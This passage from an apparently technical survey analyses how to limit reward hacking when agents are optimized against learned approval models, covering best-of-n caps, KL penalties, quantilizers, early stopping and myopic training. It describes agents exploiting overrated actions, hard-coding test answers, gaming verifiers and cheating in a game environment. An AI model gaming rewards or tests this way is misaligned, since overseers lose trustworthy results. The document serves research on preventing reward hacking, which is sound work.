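For the good action in the four-action example, $F$ is 0.999 and $F_-$ is 0.9. With ten candidates, it wins with probability $0.999^{10}-0.9^{10}$, or 0.64. The same calculation for all four actions gives these results:

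| $n$ | Probability of the exploit | Mean approval | Mean true value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 2.19 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 3.26 | −5.59 |

True value peaks at $n=21$. With fewer candidates, the agent often has no good action to choose from. At $n=10$, for example, about 35 percent of batches contain only poor and fair actions. Once $n$ is well above 21, nearly every batch already contains a good action, so extra candidates mostly add chances to draw the exploit.

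The quantilizer with $q=0.1$ also holds the exploit to 1 percent, but its true value is 1.88, compared with 1.53 for best-of-10. Best-of-n raises the probability of most actions by less than the cap allows. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, when scores are continuous, an action that outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's actions becomes $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely. With $n=10$, this multiplier is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median, whereas the quantilizer makes every action in the top tenth 10 times as likely. However, best-of-10 needs only ten candidates.

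The cap has to cover retries as well. Beirami and colleagues analyse a variant that keeps drawing until a candidate reaches a score threshold. If a fraction $w$ of the reference policy's actions reach the threshold, each of those actions becomes $1/w$ times as likely. In the example, a threshold of 2 gives the same policy as the 0.1-quantilizer, but a threshold of 3 makes the agent keep drawing until it finds the exploit, which takes 1,000 draws on average. A coding agent that starts afresh until its tests pass does much the same thing. The designer should count each attempt as a candidate and stop the agent after $n$ attempts.

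### How repeated training rounds multiply the pressure

Training on winners is often worth repeating, because the improved policy can supply better candidates for the next round. But each round raises the cumulative probabilities to the power $n$ again. If the copy imitates the winners perfectly and the approval model stays the same, then

$$F\;\longrightarrow\;F^{\,n}\;\longrightarrow\;F^{\,n^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\cdots\;\longrightarrow\;F^{\,n^k}$$

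After $k$ rounds, the policy is the same as a single selection from $n^k$ candidates. Two rounds at $n=10$ are equivalent to best-of-100 and three to best-of-1,000, so the true value in the example falls from 1.53 after one round to 0.86 after two and −5.59 after three. Over those three rounds, the designer has generated only 30 candidates per situation and may never have used an $n$ above 10.

The optimization pressure also multiplies when the designer uses best-of-n selection both to train the policy and to choose its actions. If a policy is trained on the best of every ten candidates and then picks the best of ten again while it acts, it behaves like best-of-100.

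To prevent this, the designer can draw every round's candidates from the original reference policy. Further rounds then provide more examples of winners, so the copy imitates best-of-$n$ more accurately without optimizing harder than it does. If the designer wants to update the source of the candidates, the product of all the values of $n$ needs a cap. Retraining the approval model between rounds can change which actions rank highest, so the equivalence above no longer holds exactly, but the product still bounds how much more likely any action can become.

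### When the KL formula is exact

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from the multiplier $n\,u^{n-1}$. A random action's percentile $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, while the winner's has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under the winner's distribution gives

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

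This calculation is exact if scores are continuous, so that no single action has positive probability and no two actions tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that otherwise it gives only an upper bound. When one action covers a range of percentiles, the calculation counts differences within that range as changes in behaviour, even though the agent takes the same action throughout.

The formula can give a value far above the true divergence. Suppose the agent has two equally likely actions and the approval model prefers one. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because at most the agent chooses the preferred action every time, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the four-action example, the true divergence is 1.17 nats at $n=10$ and 2.44 at $n=100$, while the formula gives 1.40 and 3.62.

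For long steps the formula is usually close. If no action has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n=16$ and no action more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. An agent that mostly chooses between a few short commands draws the same action repeatedly, and the formula can then be far too high. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate for such cases that uses $\varepsilon$, the reference policy's probability of the winning action:

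$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

At $n=10$ in the example, this averages 1.21 nats over the possible winners, much closer to the true divergence of 1.17. They conjecture, based on tens of thousands of random numerical tests, that the average is never below the true divergence, but they have no proof.

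A designer who uses the standard formula to choose $n$ for a KL budget will pick a smaller $n$ than the budget allows. The ratio cap does not need to be corrected for this.

### Many selections in one task

An $n$ that looks harmless for a single response may be much too large for an agent that selects at every step, because the agent gets many chances to find an exploit. If the reference policy takes a top-scoring exploit at 0.1 percent of steps, then $n=10$ raises the chance of at least one exploit in 50 steps from 4.9 to 39 percent. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can raise it by the same amount. To keep the chance below 10 percent, the designer could set $n$ no higher than 2.

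Divergence also accumulates across steps. Beirami and colleagues prove that when a model selects block by block, its total KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the formula above. For 50 steps at $n=10$, the bound is 70 nats. Picking the best of ten complete attempts at the task would lower the bound to 1.40 nats, but the selection would no longer be myopic.

Selecting at every step also finds high scores with far fewer candidates than selecting among whole responses. Beirami and colleagues note that block-by-block selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates per selection. This saves computation, but a designer shouldn't copy a per-step cap from experiments on whole responses.

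### Tuning n on trusted labels

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called HedgeTune to choose $n$. The designer samples actions from the reference policy and collects both an approval score and a trusted score for each. The code converts the approval scores to percentiles. If $v(u)$ is the trusted score at percentile $u$, best-of-n has an average true value of $\int v(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$, and the code looks for the $n$ at which this stops rising:

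$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

It then rounds the answer to a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded measure of true value has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. This is too strong, as adding a fifth action to the four-action example shows. The new action has a true value of 2 and the highest approval of all, and the reference policy takes it once in 100,000 steps. True value still peaks near $n=21$ and falls below −9 at $n=5{,}000$, but it climbs back to almost 2 by $n=1{,}000{,}000$. Gao and colleagues' riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water had a similar rise, fall and rise. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true value rises and falls at most once as approval rank increases. Otherwise the equation can have several solutions, one of which may be the bottom of the dip, so a designer should plot the whole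 curve before trusting a solution.

The cap on $n$ also depends on how many of the top-ranked actions have trusted labels. If a sample of 1,000 actions happens to contain no exploit, the fitted curve never falls, so the algorithm does not limit $n$.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They set true value equal to the approval score except among the top-scoring responses, where true value fell as approval rose. As $n$ grew, the true value of best-of-n rose and then collapsed, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when true value and approval differed only in the top 5 percent of responses, a tuned version of soft selection, described below, gave about 10 percent more true value than plain best-of-n from $n\approx 50$ upward.

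A second test used learned approval models. The researchers took a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard and trained small approval models, of about 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. For some of these models, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When overoptimization occurred, they could find a setting that avoided the resulting decline in gold-model scores. The best setting was to ignore the approval model and keep the reference policy if the approval model's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start.

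Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune to several scorers. They use a small set of trusted labels to choose a weight for each scorer, which can be negative if the scorer is misleading. They also show why scorers with similar errors add little. In their simplest model, no number of equally reliable scorers with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 can do better than two independent ones.

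### Softening the choice

Instead of always taking the winner, the code can pick among the $n$ candidates at random, favouring those with higher approval. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{A(a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{A(a_j)/\beta}}$$

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, the choice becomes uniform and the agent returns to the reference policy. With many candidates, soft selection approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with the same β, without any training. The paper proves that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If approval lies between 0 and 1, it is at most

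$$\frac1n\,\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)$$

which is 0.014 nats for 100 candidates at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the bound is 55 nats, too loose to be useful.

Matching the penalized optimum closely isn't always desirable. With the four-action scores and β = 0.5, that optimum chooses the exploit a quarter of the time. Soft selection from ten candidates chooses it at most 1 percent of the time, because the ratio cap of $n$ still applies.

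Whether softening helps depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, ordinary selection from 100 candidates has a true value of 0.86. Soft selection on the raw approval scores raises this to only about 0.88, even at the best β. The exploit scores 4 and the good action scores 2, so any β large enough to stop selection from favouring the exploit also stops it from favouring good actions over fair ones.

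Khalaf and colleagues apply the formula to percentiles instead, which puts the exploit at 1, the good action at 0.999 and the fair action at 0.9. With β = 0.01, the code almost always picks a good action or the exploit, giving the exploit only slightly more weight, and true value rises to about 1.87. The example favors this method because all the good actions tie just below the exploit. With finer scores and many candidates, a top-ranked exploit could become about $1/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy.

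A version called Best-of-Poisson avoids having to set both $n$ and β. Before each selection, the code draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and uses the result as $n$. When scores are percentiles, the resulting KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of a KL-penalized optimum with the same average score. No action becomes more than $\mu+1$ times as likely, since that is the average number of candidates.

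### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues looked for a method whose guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. They compare the agent with a better policy $\pi^*$, and they measure how readily the reference policy produces the better policy's actions by a quantity called *coverage*:

$$C=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

A low value is better. A policy that always takes the good action in the example has a $C$ of 1/0.099, or about 10. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the approval model's mean squared error under the reference policy, and $R$ the largest possible score. With enough candidates, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

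$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows because the agent has more chances to draw a good action. The second term comes from errors in the approval model and grows with $n$. By the ratio cap, best-of-n makes no action more than $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error under best-of-n is at most $n\varepsilon^2$ and the average size of an error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

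Balancing the two terms gives a best $n$ proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring $R$ and the logarithm. The guaranteed loss then shrinks only as fast as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. Cutting the approval model's error a thousandfold lowers this bound only a hundredfold, while the best loss achievable by any method falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

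Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves that faster rate by sampling from the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty, introduced earlier as a training objective. The code draws a batch of candidates and gives each a weight of $\max\{0,(A(a)-\nu)/\beta\}$, with $\nu$ set so that the weights average 1. It then considers each candidate in turn, accepting it with probability proportional to its weight, and executes the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it executes one further draw from the reference policy.

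β now sets the strength of the limit, and drawing more candidates only makes the sampling more accurate. In the example, a β of 0.3 corresponds to the chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.15, so true value settles at 1.34 however many candidates the code draws. Best-of-n with unlimited candidates would end at −10. A badly chosen β can still give poor results, and the ideal value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the designer usually doesn't know.

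The researchers tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n with 8,192 responses and the smallest reward model lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6 percent, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model and the same number of responses, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 percent.

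Huang and colleagues chose the best β for the pessimistic method but kept $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n, which favoured the pessimistic method. Even so, many of the differences were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal.

### Selecting single steps

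Agents can benefit from choosing among a few candidates per step. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to score candidate actions at each step of a task. As the number of candidates grew from one to nine, the success rate rose steadily, from 48.7 to 55.7 percent on TauBench and from 49.8 to 54.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, two agent benchmarks. These results are encouraging for small caps but provide no evidence about larger ones. In the four-action example, true value is also still rising at $n=9$.

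Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, studied searches that use a process reward model to decide which partial solutions to extend. They show theoretically that as the reasoning gets longer, partial solutions that can't succeed become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores. The search then extends these and discards better ones. Their method assumes that the scores could be wrong by some plausible amount and chooses what to extend based on the worst case. Without any training, it improved on ordinary guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average, and it beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. An agent that immediately executes the highest-scoring candidate at each step can also face more misleading scores as a task goes on, although it isn't running this kind of search.

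The direction of the approval model's errors also matters. If the model underrates one good candidate, another good one can often be selected instead, but a single overrated candidate can outscore all the good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in training. Policies learned to exploit process verifiers that erred towards approval, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only diluted the training. The paper recommends using a verifier that errs on the strict side and testing which answers it would select before training against it. In its experiments, selection errors predicted what would go wrong, but the verifier's overall accuracy did not. The evidence is limited to a narrow family of tasks about access rules and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and several conditions had only one training run.

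## Stopping training before the approval model is exploited

Unlike best-of-n selection, which applies optimization pressure in a single choice, reinforcement learning builds it up over many small updates, so a designer can also limit it by ending training early. This requires no change to the reward, but the designer has to know when to stop.

### How training time corresponds to a KL penalty

The correspondence is exact for an idealized update, the *natural gradient*, which sizes each change by its effect on the policy's probabilities instead of on the model's parameters. Suppose a myopic agent can adjust the probability of each action separately. As *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows, an exact update with step size $\eta$ multiplies each probability by an exponential of the action's approval and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

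$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}$$

The factors from successive updates multiply. After $k$ updates from the reference policy, or a total training time of $t=k\eta$, the policy is

$$\pi_t(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{tA(a)}}{Z_t}$$

This policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that it is the only optimum. In the four-action example, true value therefore peaks at $t=0.87$, and by $t=2$ it is well below the reference policy's.

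A designer can combine the two limits. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) shows that when training includes a KL penalty, the $t$ in the exponent becomes

$$\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}$$

The exponent grows like $t$ at first and levels off at 1/β. With β = 0.5, full training ends at the true value of −1.35 given earlier. Stopping at $t=1$ gives an exponent of 0.79 and a true value of 0.85, so early stopping can compensate for a penalty that is too weak.

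### Why real training doesn't keep to the formula

Real training learns from sampled actions, and a sample of 1,000 misses the exploit 37 percent of the time. Until the exploit is sampled, no update rewards it directly. After that, its probability can rise quickly, because each update that makes it more likely also makes it more common in the next batch. GRPO can make the first update toward the exploit large, because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 is an exploit and the other 15 have equal scores, the exploit's adjusted reward is √15, or about 3.9, however small its lead in approval.

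A run can therefore look safe for a long time and then deteriorate within a few updates. In another run with the same settings, the agent may find the exploit much sooner, so a stopping time that worked once isn't a safe limit for the next run.

Many algorithms also use ordinary gradients, which favour actions that are already common. With exact ordinary gradients, the exploit in the example would at first gain probability a thousand times more slowly than under the natural gradient. The good action would dominate long before the exploit began to grow quickly, so early stopping would work much better than the formula suggests. But ordinary gradients also delay learning of rare good actions. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary gradient methods can take exponentially long when the best action's probability is too close to zero.

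Neural networks don't adjust each action separately. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) shows that all the training samples contribute to the change in any one output. Rewarding a program that handles an empty list as a special case could therefore make hard-coded test answers more likely, even if the agent has never produced one.

The number of updates is also a poor measure of pressure because the same number can move the policy farther later in training. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If a policy is 1 nat from the reference after 100 steps, it will be about 4 nats away after 200 and 9 after 300. If evaluations happen at fixed intervals, the policy therefore moves farther between them as training goes on.

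### Why the approval curve alone cannot serve

Under the exact updates above, the two curves have simple slopes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(A)\qquad\qquad\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(A,V)$$

Here $V$ is true value. A variance is never negative, so approval never falls. True value peaks when its covariance with approval reaches zero, meaning that among the actions the policy now takes, higher approval no longer goes with higher true value. The first equation does not depend on $V$, so if the exploit in the example were instead an excellent solution with a true value of 4, the approval curve would be identical, and stopping early would be a mistake.

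*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that, in practice, training against a fixed learned reward model almost always raises that model's score. Waiting for the score to level off can still stop training too late, as a toy model in *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates. The approval score is $1-e^{-\theta}$, where training increases $\theta$, and the true value is lower by $0.15\,\theta$. True value peaks at 0.565 on step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while approval climbs from 0.847 to 0.969. The researchers simulated a rule that stops training after four noisy evaluations without improvement. On average, the rule stopped at step 9.2 with a true value of 0.560 when it tracked true value, and at step 19.0 with a true value of 0.547 when it tracked approval.

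This loss is small only because true value declines slowly here. If the 0.15 were 0.45, true value would peak at 0.19 on step 2. The approval curve would be unchanged, so the approval rule would still stop near step 19, where true value would be about −0.17.

### Signals that use other information

A fall in trusted evaluation scores is the most direct signal to stop training, but it is slow and expensive to obtain. A variant based on the covariance above needs only one checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. The designer collects trusted scores for a batch of the checkpoint's actions and checks whether they still rise with approval. This test can miss rare exploits. At the peak in the example, the exploit has a probability of 1.6 percent, so about a fifth of batches of 100 actions contain none and make further training look safe.

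A KL limit needs no trusted labels during the run, so the code can check it after every update. The limit has to come from an earlier plot of true value against divergence, and a rare exploit can still become common while divergence stays below the limit. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) warns that a KL estimate from sampled data does not by itself show that the true divergence is within the limit.

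A held-out approver is a second approval model that never contributes to the reward. If the first model's scores keep rising while the second's fall, the agent has probably found an error that only the first one makes. This check takes only slightly more compute than a KL limit, but it misses exploits that work on both models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that training against a conservative ensemble can reduce overoptimization, but if the second model is added to the ensemble, its agreement with the first is weaker evidence of true value.

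An automatic detector can also determine when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the result depends on how closely its judgments match people's.

These signals work best together. A designer can use a KL limit as a hard stop, run extra trusted evaluations when the approvers disagree, and base the final decision about stopping on those evaluations.

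### A ceiling on the approval score

The designer can also stop training when mean approval reaches a level beyond which further increases have been found to make results worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) named this level the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score compared its wording with a reference reply, and another checked whether the two replies had the same intent. They used an average of other text-quality metrics in place of human ratings. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell.

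Two scores can reach their proxy points at different times, so no single stopping time suits both. The points also shift when the agent trains on both scores, because the scores are correlated. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the trusted evaluation as a function of both scores and used the two scores at its highest point as targets.

Their best method keeps training but holds each score at its target. It raises the weight on a score that is too low and lowers the weight on one that is too high, below zero if necessary. Apart from meeting these targets, the agent is trained only to stay close to the reference policy. This method did better in evaluations than PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10 percent too low made performance level off early, and targets 10 percent too high caused overoptimization.

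With a single approval model, an ideal version of this method has no advantage over stopping at the ceiling. The policy with the lowest KL divergence at a given mean approval is again the reference policy weighted by $e^{tA(a)}$, so both methods end at the same point.

A ceiling on mean approval doesn't limit how the agent reaches it. In the four-action example, the quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a mean approval of 2.02 and a true value of 1.88. Exact natural-gradient training reaches the same mean approval with a true value of −0.84, because it relies much more on the exploit. The designer should therefore find the ceiling using the same training method that the ceiling will limit.

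Later papers address two practical weaknesses of the original method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to one learned reward model, locating the proxy point several times and using the most conservative value because the point can vary between runs. The original method's convergence theory covers the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy that a designer would deploy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final policy under a modified algorithm. Both approaches still need trusted evaluations to locate the ceiling.

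### A stopping rule based on angles

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that requires only a bound on how wrong the score can be. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. When there is only one step, the coordinates are the action probabilities. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest.

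Training on a proxy reward first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid, typically because some action's probability has reached zero. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further, so this risk grows as training continues.

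Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two reward directions is at most $\theta$. If an update makes an angle of $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction could be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. True reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The designer should therefore stop before the first update for which

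$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}\;<\;\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise per unit of distance. With $\theta=30$ degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half that rate. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

If the bound is correct, no update before training stops lowers true reward. If the rate of gain also falls steadily during training, the chosen policy has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the training path. A bound that is too loose only makes training stop sooner, but one that is too tight can allow as much damage as unlimited training.

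Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as reward could fall under any reward function within the angle, even if the true reward would keep rising. The researchers suggest collecting more trusted judgements when training stops, which could narrow the angle and allow training to continue.

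Myopic agents showed slightly smaller falls in these experiments, although the discount factor explained only about 1 percent of the variation.

The rule would be hard to use for a language model because the angle gives equal weight to every possible action, however rare. In the four-action example, the angle is 143 degrees because the exploit counts as much as any other action. Beyond 90 degrees, no update is guaranteed to help, so a designer who knew the angle and followed the rule would never begin training, even though early training from the reference policy raises true value. An angle estimated only from common actions would be much smaller, but the guarantee would not hold for it.

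### Delay, noise and the choice of checkpoint

Any signal the designer uses arrives after the policy has changed. In one of PURE's collapses, rewards and accuracy crashed within five updates, so a check every 20 updates could have come too late. Frequent checkpoints let the designer return to an earlier policy. *EvalStop* (2026), a scheduler for training jobs, ends a job after evaluation results worsen $k$ times in a row and keeps the checkpoint from before the decline.

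Requiring several declines reduces false alarms. If quality is constant and the readings are independent, the chance that any given four come in descending order is 1 in 24. But a larger $k$ lets a real decline continue for longer. More trusted judgements per evaluation help with both problems. A pass rate of 70 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so a two-point fall can easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,100 tasks.

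Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result favours lucky results. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each is tested on a fresh set of 200 tasks, the best result will overstate its checkpoint's pass rate by about 6 percentage points on average. The choice also favours any checkpoint that exploits a flaw in the trusted evaluation. The designer should retest the chosen checkpoint on tasks that weren't used to choose it. A checkpoint from very early in training still needs this test, since a policy can look safe merely because it accomplishes little, as in Heath's undertrained pilot.

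The checkpoint with the highest true value may already exploit the approval model. At the peak in the four-action example, the exploit is 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, but gains from better ordinary actions still outweigh the harm. If the designer resumes training from that checkpoint, a sample of 1,000 actions will contain about 16 exploits instead of about one, so training will reinforce the exploit from the start unless the approval model has been corrected.

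After discovering an exploit, the designer can compute its probability under each saved checkpoint and under the reference policy. This takes much less compute than sampling until the exploit appears. Returning to a checkpoint where that probability has barely risen may lose some real improvement. The designer should also check reworded versions of the exploit, since training may have spread its probability across many phrasings.

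## What the limits cost in task performance

All four limits keep the agent near its ordinary behaviour, which holds it back from some excellent actions as well as from exploits. The agent may rarely take an excellent action because the reference policy rarely does, or it may miss the best action because the method chooses at random among several acceptable ones. It also loses some foresight even without a limit, because training rewards each step only for that step's approval.

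### Excellent work that the reference policy rarely produces

If the reference policy takes an excellent action with probability $p$, an agent under a ratio cap of $c$ takes it with probability at most $cp$. A cap of 10 lets the agent raise the probability of an action from one in twenty to one in two, but it can raise a probability of one in ten thousand only to one in a thousand, which makes almost no difference to the agent's results.

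This loss grows quickly with the distance between ordinary and excellent work, because the two tend to differ in several places at once. If a good program needs four unusual design choices, and the reference policy makes each independently with probability 0.1, the policy writes that program once in 10,000 attempts on average. Best-of-n selection then needs about 23,000 candidates for a 90 percent chance of drawing it, and a fifth such choice would multiply that number by ten.

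Under a KL penalty, each choice adds only 2.3 nats, so a policy that always writes the program has a divergence of 9.2 nats. But the optimal policy under the penalty is more likely to write the program than to take an action that the reference policy takes half the time only if the program's approval is higher by more than β ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5β. The program needs this lead even when the approval model ranks the two actions correctly. *GARDO* (He et al.) points out that a correct ranking causes no reward hacking, so the penalty is unnecessary in those cases.

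A better reference policy reduces the performance loss. If the designer first trained the model on good examples, raising the probability of each choice to 0.5, the program would appear once in 16 attempts on average, and a set of 16 candidates would include it 64 percent of the time.

### What one-step optimization gives up

A myopic agent learns only the far-sighted moves whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

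Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a top player's approval might have been high enough. Lindner replied that a panel of experts could debate each move, and that people are much better at judging ideas than inventing them. Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's position estimates and seeing how far it surpassed that amateur.

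MONA does at least have a lower bound on performance if approval is exact. Let $v_E(s)$ be the reward that an expert would go on to collect from situation $s$, and let approval equal the expected value of $v_E$ in the next situation $s'$. MONA then chooses

$$\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\,v_E(s')\,\big]$$

The action a MONA agent chooses is the best one if the expert will handle the rest of the task, so it is at least as good as the expert's own choice. The same argument applies at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude in Theorem C.4 that a MONA agent collects at least as much reward as the expert from any situation. They call this a "1-step" improvement over the expert and imitation a "0-step" improvement.

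A tight limit removes that improvement. If the reference policy imitates the expert and the limit allows no departure from it, the agent only matches the expert. How much improvement is lost under a looser limit depends on how often the expert already takes the best action. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each one the expert takes the best action 60 percent of the time and otherwise loses one point. The expert loses 8 points per task on average. With a ratio cap of 1.25, the agent can take the best action 75 percent of the time and lose 5 points on average. With a cap of 1.67, it can lose none. If the expert took the best action only once in 1,000 steps, even a cap of 10 would allow less than 1 percent of the possible improvement.

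The theorem is about the specified reward, which may differ from true value, and its guarantee is weak when errors in approval are large. If the approval model can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ about any action, the agent's choice can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the expert's at each step, or $40\varepsilon$ over 20 steps. For a learned model, $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the error on the exploit the model overrates most, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

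A designer can restore foresight by letting the agent optimize over several steps, but this is unreliable. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out worse later. In the paper's Camera Dropbox game, longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without cheating.

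### The same four actions under each method

The four-action example isolates the loss from random choice. It lasts one step, so foresight doesn't matter, and the reference policy already takes the good action 9.9 percent of the time. An ideal agent would always take that action and get a true value of 2. The table splits each method's shortfall from 2, at its best setting, into the part due to the exploit and the part due to the poor and fair actions.

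| Method | Lost to poor and fair actions | Lost to the exploit | Mean true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KL penalty, β = 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Best-of-n, $n=21$ | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.88 |

Early stopping with exact updates passes through the same policies as the KL penalty, so it also peaks at 0.86.

The example favors the quantilizer because the good actions and the exploit together make up exactly the top tenth, so $q=0.1$ excludes every action with lower approval. The good actions also all have the same value, so choosing among them at random loses no value. The KL penalty does badly because the exploit's approval is twice that of the good actions. Any β low enough to make the poor and fair actions rare also makes the exploit common. If the exploit's approval were 2.1 instead of 4, the penalty's best true value would rise to about 1.78,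 higher than best-of-n's. The results for best-of-n and the quantilizer would not change, because those methods use only the ranking.

The quantilizer would still come first. In a single situation it always does, provided that the designer finds the best $q$, because both other methods are blends of quantilizers, and a blend can't do better on average than its best component. In best-of-n selection, the winner is a random reference action from among those that outrank the runner-up, so the runner-up determines $q$. With 21 candidates, $q$ averages 0.09, which is close to the ideal, but it varies from batch to batch. The KL-penalized policy with β = 1.15 is equivalent to imitating the reference policy 49 percent of the time, quantilizing at $q=0.5$ 34 percent of the time and at $q=0.1$ 16 percent of the time, and taking the exploit the remaining 1 percent.

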